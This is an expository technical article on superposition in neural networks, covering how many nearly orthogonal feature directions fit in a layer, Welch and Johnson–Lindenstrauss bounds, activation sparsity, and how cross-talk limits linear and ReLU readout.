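# What limits how many features a neural network can store: packing bounds, activation sparsity and nonlinear readout

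## Features, directions and superposition

Superposition means that a layer of a neural network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, writes that a network has only thousands of dimensions per layer but seems to represent millions of distinct concepts. Researchers explain this with two pieces of mathematics. One concerns how many directions fit in a space, and the other concerns how many properties are present on a single input and how a later layer recovers them. The two suggest different limits on how many properties a layer can represent.

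### Activations and the residual stream

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of $d$ numbers, its activations, where $d$ is the layer's width. A layer of width 3 might produce (0.2, −1.1, 0.7) for one sentence and (1.4, 0, 0.3) for another. Each list can be treated as an arrow from the origin in $d$-dimensional space.

The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how closely their directions match. It equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 for opposite directions. The arrows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have cosine 0.6. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually orthogonal directions, but when $d$ is large it can hold many more if small cosines, say between −0.1 and 0.1, are allowed. Two random directions have a cosine of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$,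 which is about 0.016 when $d$ is 4,096. The largest absolute cosine between any two directions in a set is called the set's coherence.

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, keeps a running vector of this sort for every token (a word or a fragment of one). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that stands for that token. Each layer applies a linear map to the stream, computes an output from the result, and adds that output back, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers below. Its width runs from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. A single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer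 model, the layers below have 100 neurons adding to the stream for every dimension it has. The stream's individual coordinates have no special status, because rotating the stream, along with every matrix that touches it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Anyone looking for what the stream holds therefore has to look along directions that may not line up with the coordinates.

### Features as directions

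A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, with a value that is zero when the property is absent. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give as examples whether a text is a question, whether it is about dogs, and whether a number should come next. Nobody has a fully satisfactory rule for which properties count, so any count of the features in a model is also imprecise. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider any function of the input, then properties that humans can understand. They settle for now on properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and acknowledge that this definition is slightly circular.

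The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a layer's activation vector $h$ is approximately a sum of feature directions, each scaled by its feature's value:

$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots + x_n w_n$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$ on this input, and $w_i$ is its feature direction, a vector with $d$ entries. For example, a layer of width 2 might have the direction (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy". A mildly cheerful text about a cat, with cat at 1 and happy at 0.5, then has activations (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.3, 0.4). Only the step from feature values to activations is linear, so the features themselves can be complicated nonlinear functions of the text.

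Garg and colleagues split the hypothesis into two claims that other writers often treat as one. Linear representation is the claim that activations are the sum above. Linear accessibility is the further claim that, for each feature, a dot product with some fixed vector recovers its value. In the cat example, the dot product of (1.3, 0.4) with the cat direction gives 1.3 instead of 1, because "happy" also contributes to it. The vector (1, −0.75) is at right angles to the happy direction, so its dot product with the activations gives the correct value, 1. The best vector for reading a feature therefore need not be the feature's own direction. With three features in two dimensions, fixed vectors can't recover all three values if those values can be anything, because different settings of the values can produce the same activation vector.

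The evidence for the hypothesis is good in some cases. The classic test subtracts the word vector for "man" from "king", adds "woman", and looks for "queen" nearby. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, ran it on a language model's embeddings and found "queen" and "girl" among the 40 nearest tokens, though "queen" did not come first. Levine cites a stronger case, in which Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in the residual stream of several chat models that predicts whether the model will refuse a request. Adding this direction switches refusal on, and subtracting it switches refusal off. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists as exceptions quantities that vary along curved surfaces in activation space and concepts that take up several dimensions. Nobody knows how common these exceptions are.

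### Sparsity and superposition

Activation sparsity means that the number of features active on one input, $k$, is much smaller than the total number of features, $n$. Text is an example, since any one text covers very few of the possible topics. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) mostly uses 10,000 features, of which 50 are active on average, so each fires with probability $p$ = 0.005 and $k = np$ = 50. When features fire independently, the actual number varies between inputs, here with a standard deviation of about 7. Garg and colleagues instead treat $k$ as a maximum and require a method to work on every possible set of $k$ active features. This worst-case guarantee is much more demanding than good performance on typical sets drawn from some distribution. Notation also differs between papers. Guo and colleagues write $m$ for the width, while Shi and colleagues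 write $d$ for the number of features, so a formula can change meaning when carried from one paper to another.

Superposition occurs when the number of features $n$ exceeds the number of dimensions $d$, so the feature directions overlap, but the values remain readable. Levine's example has five features in two dimensions, with directions that form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have cosine 0.31. If only features 1 and 2, which are neighbours, fire with value 1, the dot product of the activation vector with direction 1 is 1.31. The extra 0.31 is interference, the error that one active feature causes in the reading of another.

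Shi and colleagues require both overlap and recoverability in their definition because polysemantic neurons, which interpretability researchers often find responding to several unrelated features, can occur without superposition. For example, if two features are stored on orthogonal directions rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, every neuron responds to both features, but the directions don't overlap and no information is lost.

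Guha notes that real language models typically have vocabularies of 30,000 to 130,000 tokens but widths of only 768 to 8,192, so their token embeddings cannot all be orthogonal. Token embeddings are an easy case because each position starts with exactly one of them. Deeper in the network, the usual evidence for more features than dimensions comes from sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation vector from a few of them. Researchers at Anthropic extracted millions of such directions from the model Claude 3 Sonnet, and Guha takes this as direct evidence of superposition. It is weaker evidence for how many features the model uses, because Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

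### Reading features back out

A readout, or decoder, is the rule that turns activations back into feature values. The simplest is linear. It takes the dot product of the activations with one fixed vector per feature and may add a constant, the bias. A more complex readout then applies a threshold or a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Sparse optimisation needs the most computation, because it searches for the combination with the fewest nonzero feature values that would produce the observed activations.

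The choice of readout matters even for two features in one dimension. Shi and colleagues point one feature right and the other left, and each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The best linear readout explains half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A ReLU readout explains $1 - p/(1-p)$ of the variance, or 99% at $p = 0.01$, and is wrong only when both features are active and cancel.

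Elhage and colleagues read out each feature by taking the dot product with its direction, adding a bias and applying a ReLU. In the pentagon, suppose the bias is −0.31 and only feature 1 fires, with value 1. The five dot products are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so the output is 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0. The readout identifies the right feature but understates its value. If neighbouring features 1 and 2 both fire with value 1, the output is 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, which is correct.

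If features 1 and 3 fire together, their directions add up to a vector of length 0.62 that lies exactly along direction 2. The readout returns 0.31 for feature 2 and zero for everything else. Sparse optimisation also picks feature 2, because feature 2 alone at 0.62 is a sparser explanation of the activations than two features at 1. The same five directions gave a perfect reading before, so the error comes from which features fired together.

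### The dispute

For a fixed tolerance on the cosine between any two directions, the number of directions that fit in $d$ dimensions grows exponentially with $d$, which follows from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. If a feature needs only a direction nearly orthogonal to the others, a layer might hold exponentially many features. Guha gives a current version of this argument and defines a model's "representational capacity" as an upper bound on the number of distinguishable directions, a kind of limit called a packing bound.

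The rival claim is that activation sparsity and the readout limit how many features a network can usefully store, and that the number of available directions becomes a limit much later, if at all. Guo and colleagues find that the width at which their small trained networks start to represent every feature grows as $k \log(n/k)$, which does not include a tolerance on pairwise cosines. For $k = 50$ active features out of $n = 10{,}000$, this gives a width of about 265, up to a constant factor.

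The two positions are closer than they sound. If we solve the formula for the number of features $n$, it is still exponential in the width $d$ when the number of active features $k$ is fixed. But the exponent is proportional to $d/k$, so doubling $k$ halves it. If $k$ grows in proportion to $d$, $n$ can grow only in proportion to $d$ as well. The readout also affects the exponent. Garg and colleagues prove that a single linear readout needs a width of nearly $k^2$, up to logarithms, to work on every set of $k$ active features. The exponent is then roughly $d/k^2$, which is much smaller once $k$ is in the dozens. Even so, they too conclude that a layer can store exponentially many features. The disagreement therefore depends on how large $k$ is in practice and what readout the later layers amount to, and counting directions does not measure either.

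In their founding 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues give both "almost orthogonal vectors" and compressed sensing as reasons why superposition is plausible. Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering a sparse vector from fewer linear measurements than it has entries, and is the source of the expression $k \log(n/k)$. They also state that sparsity limits the harm from interference, because sparse features rarely fire together, and that nonlinear activation functions can filter out small amounts of noise. Guha builds on the near-orthogonality half of this explanation. Guo and colleagues build on the compressed-sensing half, and credit Elhage and colleagues with having used the compressed-sensing bound to estimate capacity. The sparsity view is a fair correction to the popular summary of the 2022 paper, but not to the paper itself, which already included it.

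### Three meanings of capacity

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers use "capacity" to mean different things. Shi and colleagues compare seven quantities that researchers have called capacity or used to discuss it. They conclude that overlapping directions, recoverable feature values and computable functions are answers to different questions. Six of the seven quantities fall into these three categories.

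| Meaning | Quantities that Shi and colleagues compare |
|---|---|
| Directions that fit | The ratio $n/d$; the fraction of a dimension each feature gets, which sums to at most $d$; the Welch bound, a floor on the largest overlap |
| Feature values that can be read back | The width one linear readout needs for any $k$ active features, nearly quadratic in $k$; the width sparse optimisation needs, about $k \log(n/k)$ |
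| Functions of features that can be computed | A ceiling of order $d^2/\log d$ on the outputs a network can compute, for a particular family of yes/no tasks |

The pentagon shows the difference between storing features, reading them back and computing with them. Its five directions fit in the plane, each with two fifths of a dimension. The features' values can be read back when one feature or two neighbours are active with value 1, but not when features 1 and 3 are. No later layer could compute from the activations whether features 1 and 3 are both present, because together they produce the same activations as feature 2 alone at 0.62.

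The remaining quantity is the number of distinguishable messages. If each of $d$ coordinates can take 16 distinguishable levels, the layer can carry at most $4d$ bits. This limit depends on numerical precision. With unlimited precision, a single coordinate could in principle carry any number of messages, so width limits information only when the noise is also specified.

Computing yes/no answers has a tighter limit than storing them. The ceiling in the table comes from Adler and Shavit (2024) and depends on assumptions about a network's depth and parameters. For the same family of tasks, storing $n$ answers takes a width of order $\log n$. A layer could therefore be wide enough to store a set of answers that a network of the same width could not compute in full.

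## How many nearly orthogonal directions fit in a space

A set of directions has coherence at most ε if the cosine between any two of them lies between −ε and ε. With ε = 0, such a set can contain at most $d$ directions in $d$ dimensions. With ε = 0.1, which allows angles between 84 and 96 degrees, nobody knows the exact maximum at the widths that language models use. Luisto (2025) points out in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* that finding this maximum is a variant of the sphere-packing problem, which mathematicians have solved in only a few dimensions.

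Constructions and limits bound the number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit in a space. A construction produces a set of some size, so at least that many directions fit. A limit is a proof that no set can contain more than some number. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the usual basis for the claim that a layer has exponentially many directions, counts as a construction because it gives a lower bound on the number of directions but no upper bound.

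### Choosing directions at random

The simplest construction uses coin flips. For each direction, flip $d$ fair coins and set each coordinate to $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$, which makes the length exactly 1. The cosine between two such directions is then the average of $d$ independent random signs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its expected value, gives

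$$P(|\cos| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$$

For $d$ = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is about one in 390 million.

A set of $n$ directions has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. The chance that at least one pair fails is at most the sum of the pairs' separate chances (the union bound), which is $n(n-1)e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. If this is below 1, some outcome of the coin flips has no failing pair, so a suitable set exists. The condition holds for any $n$ up to about

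$$n = e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

The formula $\exp(ε^2 d/4)$ grows exponentially with the width $d$. At $d$ = 4,096 it gives about 13 directions at ε = 0.05, 28,000 at ε = 0.1 and 6×10¹⁷ at ε = 0.2. Because the exponent contains the square of ε, doubling the tolerance raises the count to its fourth power.

The guarantee of thirteen directions is far too low, since the space holds 4,096 exactly orthogonal ones. It is low because the method is weak, and small changes to the method can raise it considerably. One is to draw $\tfrac12 e^{d\varepsilon^2/2}$ directions and delete one from every pair that is not nearly orthogonal. This leaves at least $\tfrac14 e^{d\varepsilon^2/2}$ directions, which doubles the exponent. At ε = 0.1, the guarantee rises from 28,000 to 196 million.

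When the tolerance is small, structured sets can contain far more directions than random ones. Two orthonormal bases are called mutually unbiased when every direction in one has a cosine of exactly $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$ with every direction in the other. *Association schemes related to universally optimal configurations* (2008) describes how to get $d/2 + 1$ such bases from Kerdock codes, a family of binary error-correcting codes, and *Complex Lines with Restricted Angles* (2013) gives another construction using complex vectors. At $d$ = 4,096 there are 2,049 bases, or 8.4 million directions, and no two directions have a cosine above 1/64, about 0.016. This is well within a tolerance of ε = 0.05, at which the coin-flip argument guarantees only 13 directions.

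Numerical search also finds more directions than the formula $e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$ gives. Luisto generated sets by random sampling, by random projection and by an optimisation that pushes directions apart. In the best set of 8,000 directions in 768 dimensions, the largest absolute cosine between any two is 0.082. At that width and tolerance, the formula gives fewer than 4 directions.

### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

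By the lemma, a linear map can send any $n$ points in a space of any dimension into a space of order $\varepsilon^{-2}\log n$ dimensions while changing the distances between them by a factor of at most $1 + \varepsilon$. The usual proof has the same two steps as the coin-flip argument. A random matrix has an exponentially small probability of badly distorting any one distance, and the union bound covers all the pairs.

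Applying the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to the origin and $n$ mutually orthogonal unit vectors gives nearly orthogonal directions in a lower-dimensional space. The vectors' lengths and mutual distances barely change, so their angles stay close to 90 degrees. The resulting guarantee is weak because the lemma holds for every possible arrangement of points. Luisto used this method in 768 dimensions for cosines up to about 1/3, with a common version of the lemma's constant, and got a guarantee of 13 directions. The direct coin-flip bound at the same width and tolerance gives 1.8 billion. Both use the same idea, but working through distances makes the exponent eight times smaller.

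Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, settled how many dimensions the lemma needs in general. Up to a constant factor, the answer is the smallest of the original dimension, $n - 1$ and

$$\frac{\log(2 + \varepsilon^2 n)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The new part is the factor $\varepsilon^2$ inside the logarithm, which matters when the tolerance is close to $1/\sqrt{d}$. Solving for $n$ gives roughly $e^{cd\varepsilon^2}/\varepsilon^2$ directions for some constant $c$. At a tolerance of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, this is a multiple of $d$, whereas the older bound gave a constant independent of $d$.

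More directions than this can exist even though the bound is "sharp", because the matching lower bound comes from the point sets that are hardest to compress, and orthogonal vectors are easier. For example, mutually unbiased bases supply about $d^2/2$ directions at ε = $1/\sqrt{d}$, far more than a constant multiple of $d$. Jain reports that the general limit for orthogonal vectors is the weaker one that Alon proved, which also follows from earlier results by Welch and Levenshtein on spherical codes (sets of points on a sphere that keep a minimum distance from one another).

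### What no arrangement can beat

The best-known limit is the Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (2009) presents its short proof in geometric terms. The dot products between $n$ unit directions form an $n \times n$ table, the Gram matrix. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $n$. Because the directions lie in $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ eigenvalues are nonzero. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is at least $n^2/d$, the value reached when $d$ eigenvalues all equal $n/d$.

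Subtracting the $n$ ones on the diagonal and dividing by the $n(n-1)$ remaining entries gives the mean-square form of the bound:

$$\text{mean squared cosine} \;\ge\; \frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}$$

The largest squared cosine is at least as big as the average one, so the coherence μ satisfies the maximum form:

$$\mu \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}$$

A set can meet the mean-square form exactly without meeting the maximum form exactly. The pentagon of the previous section has cosines of 0.31 and −0.81, and their squares average 0.375, which equals the lower bound (5 − 2)/(2 × 4). But its largest absolute cosine is 0.81, above the maximum form's lower bound of 0.61. To meet the maximum form exactly, a set must also have equal absolute cosines.

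When $n$ is much larger than $d$, the mean-square bound approaches $1/d$. It is already $0.9/d$ with ten times as many directions as dimensions, and it never exceeds $1/d$. Random directions have a mean squared cosine of exactly $1/d$ on average, so by this measure they are almost as good as any arrangement could be. At $d$ = 4,096, going from 41,000 random directions to 10¹⁷ leaves the typical overlap at about 0.016 and increases only the overlap of the rare worst pairs. The interference that builds up when many features are active depends more on the typical overlap than on the maximum.

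The maximum form turns into a limit on the number of directions when ε is below $1/\sqrt{d}$. *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) gives the rearranged version:

$$n \le \frac{d(1-\varepsilon^2)}{1-d\varepsilon^2}$$

At $d$ = 4,096 and ε = 0.01, at most 6,937 directions fit, which is less than twice the width. As ε rises to $1/\sqrt{d}$ = 0.0156, the denominator of the bound goes to zero and the bound no longer limits the number of directions. The 8.4 million directions of the mutually unbiased bases fit at that tolerance. The maximum number of directions therefore stays close to the width when ε is below about $1/\sqrt{d}$ and can be far larger above it.

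The simple Welch bound never requires a coherence above $1/\sqrt{d}$, so it doesn't limit the number of directions at larger tolerances. Two other bounds do. Alon's bound, as *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* states it, allows at most $2^{c\,d\varepsilon^2\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ directions, where $c$ is an unspecified constant. Its exponent is larger than that of the random construction by a factor of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Welch's original theorem, which *Continuous Welch bounds with Applications* (2021) gives in full, also includes higher-order bounds that replace the squares of the cosines with their fourth, sixth and later even powers. These bounds have no unknown constant, so they can be computed exactly. The last row of the table uses the order that gives the tightest bound for each tolerance.

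| Directions at width 4,096 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least, from coin flips | 13 | 28,000 | 6×10¹⁷ |
| At least, from coin flips with pruning | 42 | 196 million | 9×10³⁴ |
| At least, from mutually unbiased bases | 8.4 million | 8.4 million | 8.4 million |
| At most, from higher-order Welch bounds | about 10⁶⁸ | about 10²²⁰ | about 10⁶⁵³ |

At ε = 0.1 the true number lies somewhere between 196 million and 10²²⁰. The spherical-code literature has tighter upper bounds. Luisto also computed a much looser one, the number of non-overlapping caps that could cover the sphere if area were the only constraint, and got 7×10⁷¹¹ for the same width and tolerance. The same method gives 10⁶¹⁸ for exactly orthogonal directions, when the correct number is 4,096.

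### The tolerance is an assumption

Apart from the scale $1/\sqrt{d}$, the geometry gives no reason to prefer one ε over another. Luisto uses 0.1 and 0.01 throughout and says these values have no special meaning. Moving from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the basic guarantee by 13 orders of magnitude. Any estimate of how many features fit in a layer of width 4,096 therefore depends mostly on ε, and whoever gives the estimate has to explain how they chose it.

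Luisto computed the cosine between every pair of token embeddings in 13 small language models. The mean ranged from 0.02 in RoBERTa-base to 0.53 in a version of DistilBERT, and most cosines were positive in almost every model. But each token embedding is probably a combination of several feature directions, so these cosines are weak evidence of how closely the model packs its features.

The tolerance ε can be derived from a requirement on the readout instead of chosen. Garg and colleagues get their guarantee for $k$ active features by dividing the error they will accept by $k$. If 50 features are active with values of at most 1, and the accepted error is 0.5, the tolerance is 0.01. At width 4,096, at most 6,937 directions fit within that tolerance. The requirement is severe because it allows for all the overlaps pushing a reading in the same direction, but deriving ε this way can greatly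 reduce the count.

### What a packing count leaves out

A packing count depends on the width and the tolerance, but not on how many features are active at once, how large their values are, or how a later layer reads them.

Feature values matter because the count treats every direction as having length 1. If two features have a cosine of 0.1 and the first is active with value 10, the dot product with the second feature's direction is 1 even when the second is inactive. The result would be the same if the second were active with value 1 and the first were inactive.

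Low coherence is not necessary for accurate readout, because the vectors that read the features can differ from the feature directions. If each of the 28,000 directions at width 4,096 with cosines below 0.1 gets one extra coordinate with value 1, every pair at width 4,097 has a cosine between 0.45 and 0.55, far outside the packing condition. But a readout that uses the old directions, with a zero in the new coordinate, returns exactly what it returned before. A shared component like this would also produce mostly positive cosines, which is the pattern in the token embeddings. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that feature directions can be highly correlated with one another as long as each is nearly orthogonal to the vectors that read the other features.

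Low coherence is not sufficient either, as three directions in a plane show. If they are 120 degrees apart, every pair has a cosine of −1/2. The Welch bound for three directions in two dimensions is 1/2, so no arrangement has lower coherence. If exactly one feature is active, dot products followed by a ReLU recover any positive value perfectly, because the other two readings are negative.

Now let all three be active with value 1. The directions add up to zero:

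$$(1, 0) + \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right) + \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right) = (0, 0)$$

The activations are also (0, 0) when no features are active. Shi and colleagues note that no decoder can therefore tell the two cases apart. The error grows without limit as all three values rise together.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) treats the three directions as red, green and blue. Adding equal amounts of all three doesn't change the activations, so white, with all three at full strength, has the same activations as black. Similarly, a dark red with red at 1/3 and the others at zero has the same activations as a salmon pink with red at 1 and green and blue at 2/3. If at most two of the primaries are ever present, and none has a negative value, every colour has its own activations and the three values can in principle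 be recovered.

The number of features that can be active before such a collision depends on more than the coherence. Reversing the third of the three directions makes them point at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Every absolute cosine is still 1/2, so the coherence is unchanged, but the direction at 60 degrees is now the sum of the other two. When the features at 0 and 120 degrees are both active with value 1, the activations are the same as when the feature at 60 degrees is active alone with value 1, so two active features are now enough to cause a collision.

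## How interference adds up when several features are active

A packing count is based on the overlap between pairs of directions, but a layer can have dozens of features active at once, and the readout of each one picks up a little interference from all the others. How many features can be active together depends on how these small errors add up.

### Signal and cross-talk

Suppose every feature direction has length 1 and a linear readout takes the dot product of the activations $h$ with the feature's own direction $w_i$. Because $h$ is a sum of scaled feature directions, the reading splits into two parts:

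$$w_i \cdot h = x_i + \sum_{j \ne i} x_j \,(w_i \cdot w_j)$$

The first part, $x_i$, is the signal. The second is the cross-talk, which is the sum of every other active feature's value times its cosine with feature $i$. If feature $i$ and three other features all have value 1, and the other three have cosines of 0.02, −0.03 and 0.015 with feature $i$, the reading is 1.005. Shi and colleagues add a residual term for anything in the activations that is not a sum of feature directions.

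If every value is either 0 or 1, a readout can treat a feature as present when its reading is above ½. Cross-talk above ½ on an inactive feature then causes a false positive, and cross-talk below −½ on an active feature causes a miss. Detecting a feature this way is easier than measuring its value. As *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) notes, a threshold works as long as the total cross-talk stays within a margin, while an accurate linear readout needs a small error on every feature.

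### A guarantee for every pattern

If no two directions have an absolute cosine above μ and all values are at most 1, then $k$ active features produce cross-talk of at most $k\mu$. The worst case occurs when every overlap has the maximum size and the same sign. A threshold at ½ therefore never fails if $k\mu < ½$.

Garg and colleagues combine this bound with random directions. By the coin-flip argument of the previous section, $n$ random directions can have a coherence as low as $2\sqrt{\ln n / d}$. Putting this into $k\mu < ½$ gives

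$$d > 16\,k^2 \ln n$$

The width has to grow with the square of the number of active features. For one million features at width 4,096, the coherence is 0.116. Cross-talk is then at most 0.46 with four active features and at most 0.58 with five, so the guarantee holds for at most four active features.

The guarantee is nearly tight for random directions. Of the 999,999 other directions, the eight most closely aligned with an inactive feature's direction have cosines of about 0.07 each with it. If exactly those eight features are active with value 1, the reading of the inactive feature is about 0.56, a false positive. More generally, *Compressed Sensing and Redundant Dictionaries* reports that once a random Gaussian measurement matrix has been drawn, thresholding almost certainly fails on some sparse signal unless the number of measurements is quadratic in the number of nonzero entries.

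Structured directions do much better. Any one million directions from the mutually unbiased bases described earlier work for every pattern of up to 31 active features at width 4,096. The cosine between any two of them is at most 1/64, so the total interference is at most 31/64, which is less than ½. By the Welch bound, this argument cannot guarantee more than 32 active features for any arrangement of one million directions at this width. *Recovery of Sparsely Corrupted Signals* (2011) calls this limit, which is of order $\sqrt{d}$, the square-root bottleneck of coherence-based guarantees.

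Ivanitskiy and colleagues find the same scaling for a dot product followed by a bias and a ReLU. With Gaussian random directions, this readout identifies the active features whenever up to order $\sqrt{d/\log n}$ features are active. With equiangular tight frames, sets of directions that meet the maximum form of the Welch bound exactly, it does so for up to order $\sqrt{d}$ active features.

### Typical inputs

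In the worst case every overlap pushes the reading the same way. The overlaps between random directions have random signs, so on most inputs they largely cancel. Each cosine has mean zero and variance $1/d$. The cosines of different active features with $w_i$ are independent, so their variances add up, and the cross-talk from $k$ active features with value 1 has

$$\text{variance} = \frac{k}{d}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{k/d}$$

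At width 4,096, four active features give a standard deviation of 0.031, compared with the worst-case bound of 0.46.

The chance of a false positive follows from the coin-flip construction. Each of the $k$ cosines is an average of $d$ random signs, so the cross-talk is a sum of $kd$ independent terms of size $1/d$. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

$$P(\text{cross-talk} \ge ½) \le e^{-d/(8k)}$$

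There are nearly $n$ inactive features, so the expected number of false positives on one input is at most $n e^{-d/(8k)}$. This is below 1 when

$$k < \frac{d}{8 \ln n}$$

For $d$ = 4,096 and $n$ = one million, the limit is 4,096/110.5, or about 37 active features. The worst-case guarantee for the same random directions covers four active features.

The gap between 4 and 37 comes partly from the comparison with random directions, since mutually unbiased bases reach 31 in the worst case. The difference in scaling is clearer at larger widths. At width 16,384, the coherence argument can guarantee at most 64 active features, however one million directions are arranged, while the typical-case limit is 148. The eight best-aligned features that caused a false positive above are very unlikely to be active together by chance. If eight random features are active, the chance that any inactive feature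 reads above ½ is less than one in $10^{22}$.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves a more general version. If the directions are uniformly random and the feature values are at most 1 in size, all readings are within ε of the true values with probability at least $1-\delta$ whenever

$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

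At ε = ½ and δ = 1%, this gives 26 active features for the same layer, which is lower than 37 because it limits the chance of any error to 1% and also covers misses.

Vompa tested how well a normal distribution describes the cross-talk by running 40,000 simulated trials for each of many combinations of active features (up to 24), total features (512 to 4,096) and width (64 to 512). The formula based on the normal distribution came close to the measured failure rate when failures were rare, which is the case that matters for the limit. The simulations also used random directions, so they do not test whether trained networks arrange features this way.

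Vompa's guarantee fixes which features are active and then draws the directions at random, whereas a trained network uses one set of directions for many inputs. Edmonds (2024) derives the same contrast between worst and typical cases in an informal note, *Random Superposition*, and points out that any fixed set of directions has some bad inputs. These are rare if the inputs are random or are chosen before the directions are drawn. Vompa's result therefore implies that most random sets of directions work on most inputs, but it doesn't guarantee that any single set works on all of them.

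### Beyond 37 active features

The limit of 37 comes from accepting at most one expected false positive, so nothing changes abruptly there. Hoeffding's inequality also overstates the chance of a false positive. Modelling the cross-talk as normal noise with variance $k/d$ gives a closer estimate.

| Active features | Standard deviation of cross-talk | Expected false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.095 | 0.07 |
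| 45 | 0.105 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 0.110 | 3 |
| 60 | 0.121 | 18 |
| 75 | 0.135 | 110 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 690 |
| 200 | 0.221 | 12,000 |

By this estimate, the readout produces one false positive per input on average when about 45 features are active. At 50 active features, it flags nearly all of them and about three inactive ones. At about 71, half of the features it flags are inactive. At 100, only one in eight is active. Whether a network can tolerate these errors depends on how later layers use the readings.

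Misses are much rarer than false positives because so few features are active. With 100 active features and a threshold of 0.5, the expected number of misses is 0.07, against 690 false positives. Raising the threshold to 0.65 gives about 1.2 misses and 16 false positives. The number of features that can be active therefore also depends on the threshold.

Measuring a feature's value takes far more width than detecting whether the feature is active. Reducing the allowed error from ½ to 0.1 raises the width in Vompa's formula 25-fold. In the layer with one million features, this lowers the basic limit from 37 active features to one. Linsefors (2024) describes this as a loss of precision in the LessWrong post *Some costs of superposition*, and estimates that a reading can distinguish about $\sqrt{d/(8k\ln n)}$ levels of a feature's value. That is about three levels with 4 active features and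 one with 37, so near the limit a reading can show little more than whether a feature is on or off.

### The same limit from a different argument

Linsefors also derived the limit $d/(8 \ln n)$, but differently. She used the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to estimate the overlap between two features as $\sqrt{8 \ln n/d}$. With $k$ active features, the errors add up like a random walk, so the total noise is $\sqrt{k}$ times the overlap between two features. Requiring the noise to be below 1 gives $k < d/(8 \ln n)$.

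The two formulas match by coincidence. In her argument, the logarithm comes from the size of one overlap, whereas in the calculation above, the overlaps are smaller and the logarithm comes from the number of inactive features that must all stay below the threshold.

A commenter correctly pointed out that the typical overlap between random directions is $1/\sqrt{d}$, and concluded that the limit should be $k < d$, without the logarithm. Linsefors agreed that she had probably been wrong to assume that the typical overlap was about as large as the worst one. But $k < d$ allows far too many active features for a threshold readout. With 4,096 active features at width 4,096, the cross-talk has a standard deviation of 1, and about 300,000 of the million features would be false positives.

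Another comment gave the example of 100 features in 100 neurons. The formula allows only 2.7 active features, but with 100 orthogonal directions, all 100 can be active without interference. Linsefors accepted this objection too. The calculation with noise of variance $k/d$ has the same flaw, because it assumes random directions, which overlap even when orthogonal directions are possible. Guo and colleagues avoid this flaw by using the smallest mean squared cosine that the Welch bound permits, which is zero when $n = d$. For one million features at width 4,096, this minimum is within half a percent of $1/d$.

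### Why the average overlap matters more than the largest

Now hold the directions fixed, as in a trained network, and let each feature fire independently with probability $p$ and value 1. The variance of the cross-talk on feature $i$ is

$$p(1-p)\sum_{j \ne i} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\approx\; k \times (\text{mean squared cosine with feature } i)$$

The noise depends on the average squared overlap between feature directions. When $n$ is much larger than $d$, this average is at least about $1/d$ by the Welch bound, so no arrangement of the directions can make the average noise variance much smaller than $k/d$.

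The largest overlap has little effect because it matters only when one of the two features is active. Suppose one pair among the million features has a cosine of 0.6. The coherence is then 0.6, and the worst-case argument can't guarantee a correct readout with even one active feature, since 0.6 is above ½. But if 37 features are active on average, each feature is active on about one input in 27,000. This pair therefore adds only about 0.00007 to the expected number of false positives per input, which is 0.07 without it.

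With one million random directions at width 4,096, the largest overlap is about 0.116 and the typical one is 0.016. Using the largest instead of the typical overlap would make the estimated noise variance 55 times too large and reduce the limit of 37 active features to below one. Edmonds multiplies the largest overlap by $\sqrt{k}$, which gives a valid upper bound on the typical noise but overstates it.

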